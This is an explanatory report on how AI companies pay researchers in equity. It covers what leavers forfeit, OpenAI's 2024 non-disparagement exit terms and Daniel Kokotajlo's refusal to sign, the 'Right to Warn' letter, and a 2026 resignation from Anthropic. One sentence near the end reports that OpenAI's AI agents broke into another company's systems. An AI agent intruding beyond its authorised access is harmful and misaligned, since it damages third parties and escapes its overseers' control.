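# Financial support for researchers who leave AI companies for safety work

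## How AI companies pay researchers, and what a leaver gives up

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. These companies also employ many of the people who work on AI safety, which is research on keeping such systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Other safety researchers work in nonprofit organisations, in universities or on their own, and some company researchers have left to join them or considered it.

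AI companies pay researchers largely in shares that employees earn over several years, so someone who leaves early normally loses the shares they have not yet earned. Researchers, funders and commentators have proposed ways to cover this loss, including direct repayment, grants for the first months after leaving and shared funds that staff would pay into. How much such schemes would have to pay depends on how the companies structure their pay.

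### How a pay package works

A researcher's pay package has up to three parts: a salary, a yearly bonus (usually a percentage of salary) and a share grant. The grant is often the largest part, and it is the only one that ties pay to staying. The company promises a number of shares at the start, which then vest, meaning that the employee earns them monthly or quarterly, typically over about four years. A leaver normally keeps the shares already earned (vested equity) and loses the rest of the grant (unvested equity).

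Many grants also have a vesting cliff, an initial period of employment during which nothing vests, so someone who leaves before it ends gets no shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives an example, though for an executive rather than a researcher. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, received 14 million share options on joining in 2024. A quarter of them, 3.5 million, vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three. Cliffs differ between companies and change over time. OpenAI has dropped a six-month cliff, according to *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*, from the news aggregator Particle.news.

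One form of grant is the share option, a right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise price", whatever the share is worth by then. VCCircle's *Anthropic's record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report, puts the average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options at $2.91. At the November 2026 offer price of $83, the holder of an average option would gain about $80 per share. The holder must first pay the exercise price, and sometimes tax too, and many companies give leavers only a few months to do so.

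A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share at no purchase price. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, Anthropic attached two conditions to its units. The employee had to complete a period of service, four years for most awards, and the company had to list its shares on a stock exchange. Until the listing, even employees who had completed their service had not received the shares.

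For years, OpenAI used its own form of compensation, profit participation units, which gave staff a claim on part of the company's future profits instead of shares. The units vested over time, so people who left gave up any unvested units, much as they would with stock. OpenAI moved to ordinary stock when it restructured in 2025.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash because they have no open market. Staff usually wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they may sell some of their vested shares to the company or to buyers it has approved. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in all, and former employees were among the sellers, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI's staff still depend on such sales because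 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has ruled out a listing in 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

After a company lists, employees can sell their shares on the public market, but generally only after a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Eligible staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and up to a further 35% after the company's annual results. Google DeepMind's researchers have the simplest position of the three groups. Alphabet has traded publicly for two decades, so they can readily sell their vested shares for cash.

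### What researchers earn

The most quoted figure for OpenAI is an average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay per employee in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported it from financial data that OpenAI had shown to investors, and Fore (2026) repeated it for Fortune in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. The average covers about 4,000 employees in all roles, not just researchers, and excludes salaries, which start above $200,000 for many jobs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts total stock-based pay at 46.2% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies.

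Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives a lower figure for the ordinary researcher, roughly $1 million a year in salary and shares, and more than $30 million for a few stars. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls these ballpark estimates. The first is based on what mid-level OpenAI researchers report on Levels.fyi, where employees post their own pay, and the second on news reports. The lower figure is compatible with the higher one, because a few enormous grants can pull an average far above what most people get, and because stock-based pay in company accounts is an expense spread over time, not a sum anyone received that year. For a typical OpenAI researcher, the Epoch figure is probably the better guide, though self-reported pay has its own biases.

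Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026), a March posting for a job in safety research, lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. An earlier version on Anthropic's own site listed $315,000 to $340,000, plus equity and possibly incentive pay. The amount of equity is harder to determine. InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries*, which collects self-reported packages, shows a lead engineer in research with a base salary of $320,000 and about $426,000 a year in stock. This is thin evidence, but the split between salary and stock is what one would expect.

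Much larger numbers circulated when Anthropic went public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* multiplied all outstanding options and stock units by $83, divided by 5,300 employees and got nearly $44 million each. The article warns that this is not what each employee holds. The figure leaves out the exercise price, but subtracting that, at $2.91 an option, lowers it by only about $1 million per employee. The uneven distribution of equity matters far more. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of today's staff joined later, when the shares already cost more. Options from 2023 and earlier had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Sacra, a private-company research firm, estimated for the Reuters report that about 2,800 current and former employees could hold vested equity worth $1 million or more before tax, but Reuters could not verify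 the estimate.

Staff who leave would lose their unvested equity, and Anthropic's filing allows a rough estimate of the total across the company. At the end of September 2026, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The other $46 billion or so still depended on further service, as did stock units covering another 1.03 billion shares.

Google DeepMind makes only the cash part of its pay public. *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind*, a 2026 posting, lists a base salary of $147,000 to $211,000 in the United States, and *Research Scientist, Gemini Retrieval and Agera, DeepMind* lists $207,000 to $300,000. Both jobs also come with a bonus and equity. A posting elsewhere in Google, *Research Scientist, Paradigms of Intelligence*, lists a bonus target of 15% with a base salary of $147,000 to $211,000. None of these postings gives a value for the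 share grant, so comparing base salaries alone would make DeepMind look much further behind its rivals than it is.

Pay varies among nonprofits. METR, an organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" in *Careers* but gives no figure there. One METR job advertisement offered $158,000 to $276,000, while Anthropic's range for alignment research starts at $350,000. The jobs are not identical, and the advertisement may predate the promise.

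FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit with an office in Berkeley, pays less. It offers research scientists $120,000 to $190,000 (*Research Scientist*) and research engineers $100,000 to $190,000 (*Research Engineer*). Using 2023 data, Kidd found in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* that safety nonprofits paid well overall, but that organisations of similar size paid different amounts for equivalent roles. He guessed that differences in funding were the main reason. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for FAR.AI might lose more than half of their salary. At METR the cut would probably be smaller, and there might be none if METR keeps its promise.

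### The cost of leaving as a sum

The financial cost of leaving has three components:

Cost of leaving = unvested equity lost + (yearly pay gap × years outside) + value lost through restrictions on vested shares

A leaver's forgone compensation is the unvested equity plus the pay gap. Until the old grant would have finished vesting, the yearly pay gap should include only salary and bonus, because those shares are already counted as unvested equity. After that, the gap should also include the new grants the company would probably have made.

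The cost of restrictions on vested shares is the hardest component to estimate. A lock-up delays a sale while the share price changes. A company may also exclude former staff from a tender offer, or ask a leaver to sign a contract that puts conditions on the shares. Many leavers lose nothing to these restrictions, but if a company could cancel vested shares outright, the loss would be larger than all the other components combined.

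An invented example shows how the parts interact. A researcher joins a company with a $400,000 salary and a share grant worth $2.4 million, which vests evenly over 48 months, or $50,000 a month, with a six-month cliff. A nonprofit would pay $180,000 and give no shares, so the pay gap is $220,000 a year. The researcher expects to spend two years outside the company, and nothing restricts the vested shares. The example leaves out taxes and bonuses.

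| | Leaves at month 4 | Leaves at month 24 | Leaves at month 24, share price doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity kept | $0 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Unvested equity lost | $2.4 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Salary lost over two years | $440,000 | $440,000 | $440,000 |
| Total cost | $2.84 million | $1.64 million | $2.84 million |

A researcher who leaves at month 4, before the cliff ends, gets none of the grant. Staying two more months would have been worth $300,000, because everything built up during the cliff vests when it ends. By month 24 half the grant has vested, so leaving costs $1.2 million less than it did at month 4.

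Doubling the share price brings the total back to $2.84 million, the same as at month 4. But the month-4 leaver has only savings from salary to live on, while the month-24 leaver holds $2.4 million in shares and could live on them for years if there is some way to sell them. The cost of leaving is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can afford to leave, because a rising share price increases both what a leaver gives up and what they already own.

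Most of this "loss" is arguably pay for work the researcher will never do. The month-4 leaver has worked four months towards the grant, which at $50,000 a month makes $200,000 of shares for work already done. The other $2.2 million was pay for the next 44 months, though it is still money given up compared with staying. This helps explain why a rise in the share price gives people such a strong reason to stay. At the original price, the grant pays $600,000 a year in shares, and another company that valued the researcher equally might offer the same. Once the price has doubled, the old grant pays $1.2 million a year, but a new $2.4 million grant at today's price would still pay $600,000.

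A doubling is a modest assumption by recent standards. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* puts Anthropic's shares at $5.61 in March 2025 and about $71.43 at the end of September 2026, nearly thirteen times as much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received stock units in June 2025 that were then worth $9.26 million. Financial Express puts the same units, all still unvested, at about $30.3 million by the end of that year. For a researcher who had joined on similar terms, the amount lost by leaving would have more than tripled in about six months.

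Even if the nonprofit in the example matched the $400,000 salary, the cost at month 24 would fall by only just over a quarter, from $1.64 million to $1.2 million.

### Why moving to a rival costs less

A researcher who leaves for another AI company loses the same unvested equity, but the new employer can replace it with a make-whole grant, which is shares or cash given to a recruit to make up for what they lose by leaving. If the researcher in the example leaves at month 24, after the share price has doubled, a rival can offer $2.4 million of its own shares and match the salary, so the move costs the researcher roughly nothing. The researcher still takes some risk, because the replacement shares usually vest over several years, may have a cliff of their own, and can fall in price. Companies seldom publish the terms of individual offers, so it is hard to say how often make-whole grants cover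 the full loss.

Epoch AI attributes rival companies' very high offers to what economists call the superstar effect. When one person's work reaches a huge market, and several slightly weaker people cannot replace that person, a small difference in ability is worth a great deal of money. One researcher's improvement to a model can reach every user of a product like ChatGPT. This may be why Meta allegedly offered packages of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI. Paying in shares also helps companies make large offers, because they spend no cash when they grant the shares.

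Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the twelve months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). These figures are from Zeki Data, which compiles them from public information. Current and former staff attributed the departures to cash-heavy offers from rivals and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet listed, but also to low morale and frustration over Google's place in the AI race.

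A nonprofit cannot compete on these terms. It has no shares to give and does not earn more when its researchers do better work, so it would have to fund any make-whole grant in cash from donations. Replacing the $1.2 million that the researcher in the example loses at month 24 would cost the nonprofit almost seven years of its own $180,000 salary for one hire. If the share price doubled, it would cost more than thirteen years of that salary. FAR.AI's *Research Lead* suggests to applicants that people who need equity in a fast-growing startup may be better suited to a for-profit lab.

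## Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement of 2024

Employees who leave a company normally keep their vested equity, but until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit papers, they could do so only if they signed an agreement that barred them from criticising the company. The terms became public soon after OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign.

Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI was to forecast the future of AI. He resigned in April 2024 because, he later wrote, he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly in trying to build AI systems generally smarter than humans. The exit agreement included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully. Kokotajlo said he and his wife thought hard about it and decided his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his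 refusal to sign.

On LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, the user simeon_c suggested that funders reward Kokotajlo for refusing to sign. Another user, hoping to raise money to repay some of what he had given up, asked how much it was. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When asked to clarify, he said he meant 85% of what the family would have owned if he had signed, which left it with $15 for every $85 given up.

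Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, put the equity at about $1.7 million in June 2024. Together, the two figures imply that the family had roughly $300,000 left, though both are loose estimates of equity that had no market price. Kokotajlo told the forum that the family was doing fine.

After refusing to sign the exit agreement, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. He could criticise the company but not reveal its secrets.

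### What the exit papers required

A set of exit papers from OpenAI (2024), with the employee's name removed, consists of a letter confirming the resignation and a contract called a General Release. Under their terms, the employee's profit participation units stopped vesting on the last day of work. Anyone with vested units then had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

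In a release of claims, a departing employee gives up the right to sue, usually in return for severance pay. OpenAI's General Release offered employees only the right to keep units that had already vested, with no severance pay.

In exchange, the employee gave up nearly every legal claim against OpenAI, known or unknown, including claims over pay, discrimination, retaliation and whistleblowing. The employee could still complain to a government agency but waived any money from the complaint.

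The non-disparagement clause barred employees from making "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. It protected the company and its officers, directors and investors. It had no end date and no exception for true statements, but it exempted statements required by law and workers' legally protected right to act together over working conditions. The same paragraph forbade employees to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with its staff, suppliers and investors.

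Another clause required the employee to keep the terms secret forever. The employee could tell a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, but was liable if any of them told someone else. This made it hard for a signer to explain why they had stopped commenting on OpenAI. In 2024, Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, thought he still could not mention that he had been under non-disparagement terms, even though OpenAI had released him from them. He asked for permission before he said anything publicly.

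OpenAI could still take back the vested units of a former employee who signed, and recover its legal costs, if it could prove that the person had broken the agreement. Employees also had little time to get advice, because the General Release became void after seven days, even though the letter allowed 60 days for a signature. Vox, the news site that exposed the terms, found the seven-day limit in two of the cases it reviewed.

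OpenAI had another means of pressure, which does not appear in the General Release. Vox reported that when departing staff objected to the threat of cancellation, the company warned instead that it could exclude them from future tender offers. Anyone excluded would have kept their units but had no practical way to turn them into cash.

### How this differed from losing unvested equity

Some LessWrong users first assumed that Kokotajlo had lost something more ordinary. One wrote that he was probably describing unvested equity, which people lose simply by quitting, and that companies usually offer some extra severance for a signature. The same user later added a correction, calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". The terms before OpenAI changed them worked like this:

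| | Leaver signs | Leaver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | Lost | Lost |
| Vested equity | Kept, but OpenAI can recover it after a breach | OpenAI can cancel it after 60 days |
| Criticism of OpenAI | Forbidden, with no end date | Allowed |
| Company secrets | Must stay secret | Must stay secret |

Kokotajlo's unvested equity was a cost of leaving, and he lost it whether or not he signed. The threat to his vested equity was a financial cost of speaking afterwards. He had already resigned when he made his choice, and he could have left on the usual financial terms by signing. His 85% therefore measures what he would give up to be able to criticise OpenAI, rather than to leave. He gave no figure for his unvested equity in the LessWrong thread.

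The threat also grew with length of service, because the people who had been there longest, and who probably knew the most about the company, had the most vested equity to lose. The invented researcher with the $2.4 million grant would normally lose the unvested $1.2 million by leaving at month 24. Under OpenAI's terms, refusing to sign could cost the vested half as well, for a total loss of $2.4 million, and staying longer would not have reduced that total.

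A researcher who signed would have kept the money but become less useful in independent safety work. One LessWrong commenter argued that a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably disqualify a person from leading an AI safety organisation, and especially from policy roles. Another user, Buck, disagreed about ordinary confidentiality agreements. He thought he had signed at least three with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk. But he considered non-disparagement agreements much more of a problem, particularly secret ones, because other people might take the signer's silence for approval. The concern about non-disparagement agreements seems right for any job that involves judging AI companies in public.

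### Vox's reports and OpenAI's reversal

Two of OpenAI's most senior safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left on 14 May 2024. Three days later, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company "for the rest of their lives", and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this passage from her article on his blog.

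Sam Altman wrote on X on 18 May, in response, that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also said he had not known about the provision and should have, as Getahun reported for Business Insider. He invited former employees who had signed the old agreements to contact him if they were worried. One LessWrong user noticed that this offer did not cover people who had refused to sign, such as Kokotajlo.

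Piper's second report, on 22 May, cast doubt on Altman's account of what he knew. According to Business Insider's summary, Altman had signed incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, that gave the holding company managing staff equity sweeping powers over that equity. His signature does not prove that he had read those passages or knew how staff were using them in exit letters, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

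His other claim, that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity, is consistent with the exit papers. But the threat could work without OpenAI cancelling anything, because someone who signed for fear of losing their units kept them and stayed quiet.

It is unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully have carried out the threat. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo without charge, argued to Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, and that an employer cannot make a worker sign a non-disparagement agreement to receive wages already earned. A court might not have accepted this argument, because OpenAI's units were not ordinary share options. Departing employees had seven days to decide and could hardly have counted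 on winning.

On 23 May, OpenAI backed down and told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also promised to remove the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and to release former staff from existing clauses, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress.

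Some former staff wanted firmer guarantees. In several of the messages, OpenAI said only that it did "not intend to enforce" the old terms, but the General Release allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides. Beth Barnes of METR, who had signed a release when she left OpenAI, said the legal status of the email she received was unclear.

The May message also left open who could sell. CNBC reported that in at least two earlier tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of units, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI told staff in June that current and former employees would now take part equally. Fortune (2024) reported that a later tender offer to the Japanese investor SoftBank, at $210 a share, had looser rules. Earlier offers had also penalised former employees who joined competitors.

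### Whether Kokotajlo kept his equity

Kokotajlo almost certainly got his equity back. OpenAI's promise of 23 May covered people who had refused to sign, and his lawyer, Lessig, referred to the equity's restoration in a CNN opinion piece that June. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, similarly says that OpenAI "initially conditioned" the equity. None of this establishes whether he later sold his units, or for how much.

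Later accounts often leave unclear whether Kokotajlo lost his equity or only risked losing it. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, writes that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, which fits the evidence. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed him in 2025. In the transcript on its website, the host says that Kokotajlo's refusal "meant risking giving up millions of dollars", but the transcript in its podcast feed omits the word "risking". The website version is the accurate one. Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he refused, and for some weeks he had good reason to think it was gone, but his refusal probably cost him little or none of it.

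### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, were current or former OpenAI staff. The other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles, including one against making or enforcing agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, or punishing such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording is broad enough to cover excluding someone from a tender offer as well as cancelling their vested equity, but it does not cover unvested equity. The letter did not ask for financial support for people who leave.

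Two of the other principles called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and for a culture of open criticism that still protected trade secrets. The last principle, which drew the most objections, was that companies would not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

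Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that this would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgement. He argued that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and safety researchers would lose influence over the decisions they most needed to affect. Amanda Askell of Anthropic doubted this, because colleagues there included her in discussions of product launches knowing that her concerns might delay them. Her example answers only part of the objection, since she was raising concerns inside the company, not publishing its confidential information. William Saunders, a signer, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that the aim was for employees to be able to get a concern addressed without having to trust the company to handle it alone.

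It is not known whether any other AI company had comparable exit terms in 2025 or 2026, and such terms are hard to detect from outside. Former OpenAI staff had signed these agreements for years before Vox's report, but the secrecy clause kept them from describing the terms. If another company used a similar clause, its former employees would have the same reason to say nothing.

### Evidence about willingness to leave

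Kokotajlo's decision is good evidence that some researchers will accept a very large personal loss on principle. When he refused to sign, he expected to lose most of his family's wealth and had no promise of repayment. His case is a poor guide to what financial support would achieve, because he refused without it. A fund might change the decision of someone who cares about the same risks but has less saved or more people to support, though one refusal doesn't show how many such people there are.

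Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI safety researcher, has said that he also gave up equity, worth close to $1 million, because he would not sign the exit papers. Like Kokotajlo, he was deciding whether to accept limits on what he could say. He had no decision to make about leaving, because OpenAI had fired him.

The motives of the people who did sign are less clear. Barnes said that financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she cared more about being known as someone who keeps agreements. She thought researchers held back their criticism mainly because of confidentiality agreements, the informal power that AI companies have over collaborators and former colleagues, and a wish to be seen as neutral experts. However, her case is limited evidence of whether money influenced people who signed, because she had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before the terms became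 public.

The most useful evidence would come from researchers who considered leaving but stayed because of their unvested equity. They were never asked to sign the exit agreement, and they have little reason to say publicly that money kept them in a job they had doubts about. OpenAI's reversal reduced the financial risk of criticizing the company for people who had already left. It did not change the incentive to stay, because a researcher who resigned the day after the announcement still lost all their unvested equity.

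## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the length of vesting cliffs

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself. The next day he said in an interview that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Unlike Kokotajlo, who had risked vested equity, Coxon gave up only unvested equity.

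Coxon had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Some headlines attributed all three years to Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to "3 years of working at the lab", although the Associated Press story beneath it mentions both companies. The mistake matters because a researcher with three years at Anthropic would have passed any normal vesting cliff long ago and would own a good deal of Anthropic stock. The shares Coxon had earned were in OpenAI, and he told Axios that he still held them.

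The size of his Anthropic grant is not public. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* describes a "potentially significant payoff", which is plausible but vague. If the grant vested evenly over four years, two more months of work would have earned him an eighth of it in about early November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. He would have had to stay another three and a half years after that to earn the rest.

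### How a cliff changes the decision to leave

Without a cliff, a four-year grant vests at 1/48 of the total each month. With a six-month cliff, the first six installments vest together, so the reward for each remaining month rises as the cliff approaches. Someone with one month to go gets 6/48 of the grant for staying that month, then 1/48 for each month after it. With a 12-month cliff, the last month before the cliff brings a quarter of the grant, twice as much as with a six-month cliff.

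In the earlier invented example, the researcher at month 4 would earn $300,000 in shares by staying two more months. That is $150,000 a month, three times the grant's normal rate. Someone who has already decided to leave therefore has a strong reason to wait until just after the cliff, even if economists find that few people do so.

The table gives the share of a four-year grant that a leaver keeps under different cliffs, assuming monthly vesting once the cliff ends.

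| Leaves after | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 8 months | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| 12 months | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 24 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Once an employee has been at a company for a year, the length of the cliff makes no difference. Dropping the cliff reduces what recent recruits like Coxon lose by leaving, but a researcher who leaves after two years still loses half of the original grant.

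### How AI companies have shortened their cliffs

Technology startups have used a one-year cliff to keep new staff for decades, according to Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. OpenAI used to do the same. It cut the cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the cliff altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Both headlines are slightly inaccurate, since OpenAI ended only the cliff, not the whole vesting period, and had already shortened the cliff to six months.

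The evidence for both changes is decent but comes mostly from one Wall Street Journal report, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg Law and Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, both rely on that report. The Journal also reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had made a similar change in the summer of 2025. Neither Bloomberg Law nor Nusca gives the length of xAI's new cliff, so xAI may have shortened its cliff or removed it.

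The six-month figure for Anthropic's cliff comes from Coxon. The options that Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, received in 2024 had a one-year cliff. Anthropic may have shortened its cliff since then, or it may use different terms for executives and researchers, or for options and stock units. Nusca names Google and Meta among the companies competing for the same people but gives no cliff length for either, and it is unclear what terms they offer AI researchers.

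Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff that the company wanted new employees to take risks without worrying that it might dismiss them before they received their first shares. This reason concerns dismissal rather than resignation, but under a six-month cliff, someone who leaves in month five gets no shares in either case. Nusca attributes the change to competition for staff. The two explanations are compatible, because a recruit who fears an early dismissal will be harder to hire.

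Carta, which makes software for tracking company shares, thinks OpenAI must consider missing out on a top researcher a bigger risk than having someone leave after six months with a considerable sum. It doubts that most startups will follow OpenAI, which seems right, because few of them have rivals that can make such large offers.

Dropping the cliff makes it easier to join an AI company as well as to leave one. A researcher who moves from another company has usually just lost unvested equity there, and a cliff at the new employer adds a period in which they could end up with nothing from either. Without a cliff, a safety researcher can take a job at an AI company, decide after four months that the work is a mistake, and keep a twelfth of the grant. A rival company can also recruit them more easily after a few months. It is hard to predict from this alone whether nonprofits would gain or lose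 researchers.

If Anthropic had used OpenAI's vesting terms, Coxon would have left with some Anthropic stock. He would then have had to give those shares away before he could claim to have no stake in the company.

### Whether giving up shares makes a warning more credible

Coxon cited his lack of Anthropic shares as a reason to believe him. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He was responding to the suspicion that AI companies and their staff talk about catastrophe because it makes their products seem all-powerful. His resignation post had already denied that the fears inside the companies were a "marketing stunt".

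Axios contrasted Coxon with other researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and "presumably" after their stock had vested. The contrast is fair about vested stock, but it leaves out part of what the earlier researchers gave up if they also forfeited large unvested grants.

Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, but his statements fit badly with an attempt to raise their value. If alarming talk makes AI look powerful and therefore valuable, it could raise OpenAI's valuation as easily as Anthropic's, and a warning that damaged only Anthropic might help OpenAI even more. But Coxon attacked both companies and was arguably harder on OpenAI, whose staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said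 people at Anthropic understood the risks but felt they had to win the race. He also wanted the companies to agree to slow down, which would probably have lowered the value of his OpenAI shares.

The objection is stronger against Coxon's later call for a pause. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) reports that in November he proposed pausing development of the most advanced models the following year so that competitors could catch up. If Anthropic were ahead at the time, the pause could benefit OpenAI, among others. This does not show that his shares influenced his view, but his argument about Anthropic's valuation leaves out this sort of conflict of interest.

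At a public event on 9 November, Stanford political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon about his OpenAI shares. Coxon called them "blood money" and explained why he kept them: "I like money, bro." NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he accepted that giving them up might strengthen his moral position, but said he would do so only if he thought donating the money would change anything. He has not disclosed how many shares he has, so it is difficult to judge how much the Anthropic loss hurt. Forgoing a few months' worth of shares would be a smaller sacrifice for someone who already owned a fortune in OpenAI stock.

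Even a very large sacrifice would be evidence only of Coxon's sincerity, because people give up money for mistaken beliefs as well as true ones. His loss makes it less likely that he was exaggerating for profit, but it isn't evidence of how likely AI is to kill people or when that might happen.

Coxon said his colleagues sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity before 2030. Other insiders can confirm or deny this part of his warning, and several Anthropic staff supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance at above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*).

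These statements are better evidence of opinion inside Anthropic than Coxon's lost shares, and none of the three researchers had to resign to make them. They don't fully match his claim, because Hubinger's "next decade" runs to about 2036, several years after Coxon's date, and three safety researchers may not represent everyone who builds AI. Staff who still own Anthropic shares can also be suspected of hype, a suspicion Coxon was trying to escape.

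Coxon's other claims were about the technology itself, and his confidentiality agreement limits what he can say about it. On 13 November he said a chart in Anthropic's presentation to investors had been "an important factor" in his leaving. The chart tracks a "compute multiplier" for pretraining. A multiplier of four means the company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Coxon read the curve as showing that Anthropic's training methods were improving faster and faster, and said the company was close to automating the improvements. The chart runs to October 2026, a month after he resigned, so he presumably had earlier internal figures in mind.

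Outsiders can't check much of this, because the chart's vertical axis has no numbers and, according to a footnote, its points are only illustrative and based on internal approximations. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the footnote made the chart meaningless, while a former Anthropic employee called it standard legal language and took the curve seriously. Coxon said he would respect his confidentiality agreement but wished he could discuss the absolute figures. Publishing those figures would do more to settle the argument than any money he might give up.

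Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, before most readers could have known about the unvested shares, so the sacrifice does not explain their reach either. Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and one from Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had about 1 million in its first 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, especially public anger about data centres, and adds that a warning can spread because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true.

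### What Coxon has done since, and who has paid

Coxon spent the following weeks giving interviews and arguing for a slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for companies and governments to "pace the frontier" of AI development, and Sam Altman agreed and delayed OpenAI's stock-market listing until 2027, according to the NPR report *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (WVIA, 2026). The announcements can't be credited to the resignation alone, because although Coxon's posts had helped make the subject urgent, so had the discovery that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into another company's systems in July.

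A few days after the Stanford event, and after much ridicule online, he reversed his position on the OpenAI shares and promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organisations. He did not specify which ones, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report from 19 November. No payment has been reported, and he may have to wait for a tender offer or a listing before he can sell. Until then, the recipients would gain from a higher OpenAI share price even if he did not, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not entirely remove it.

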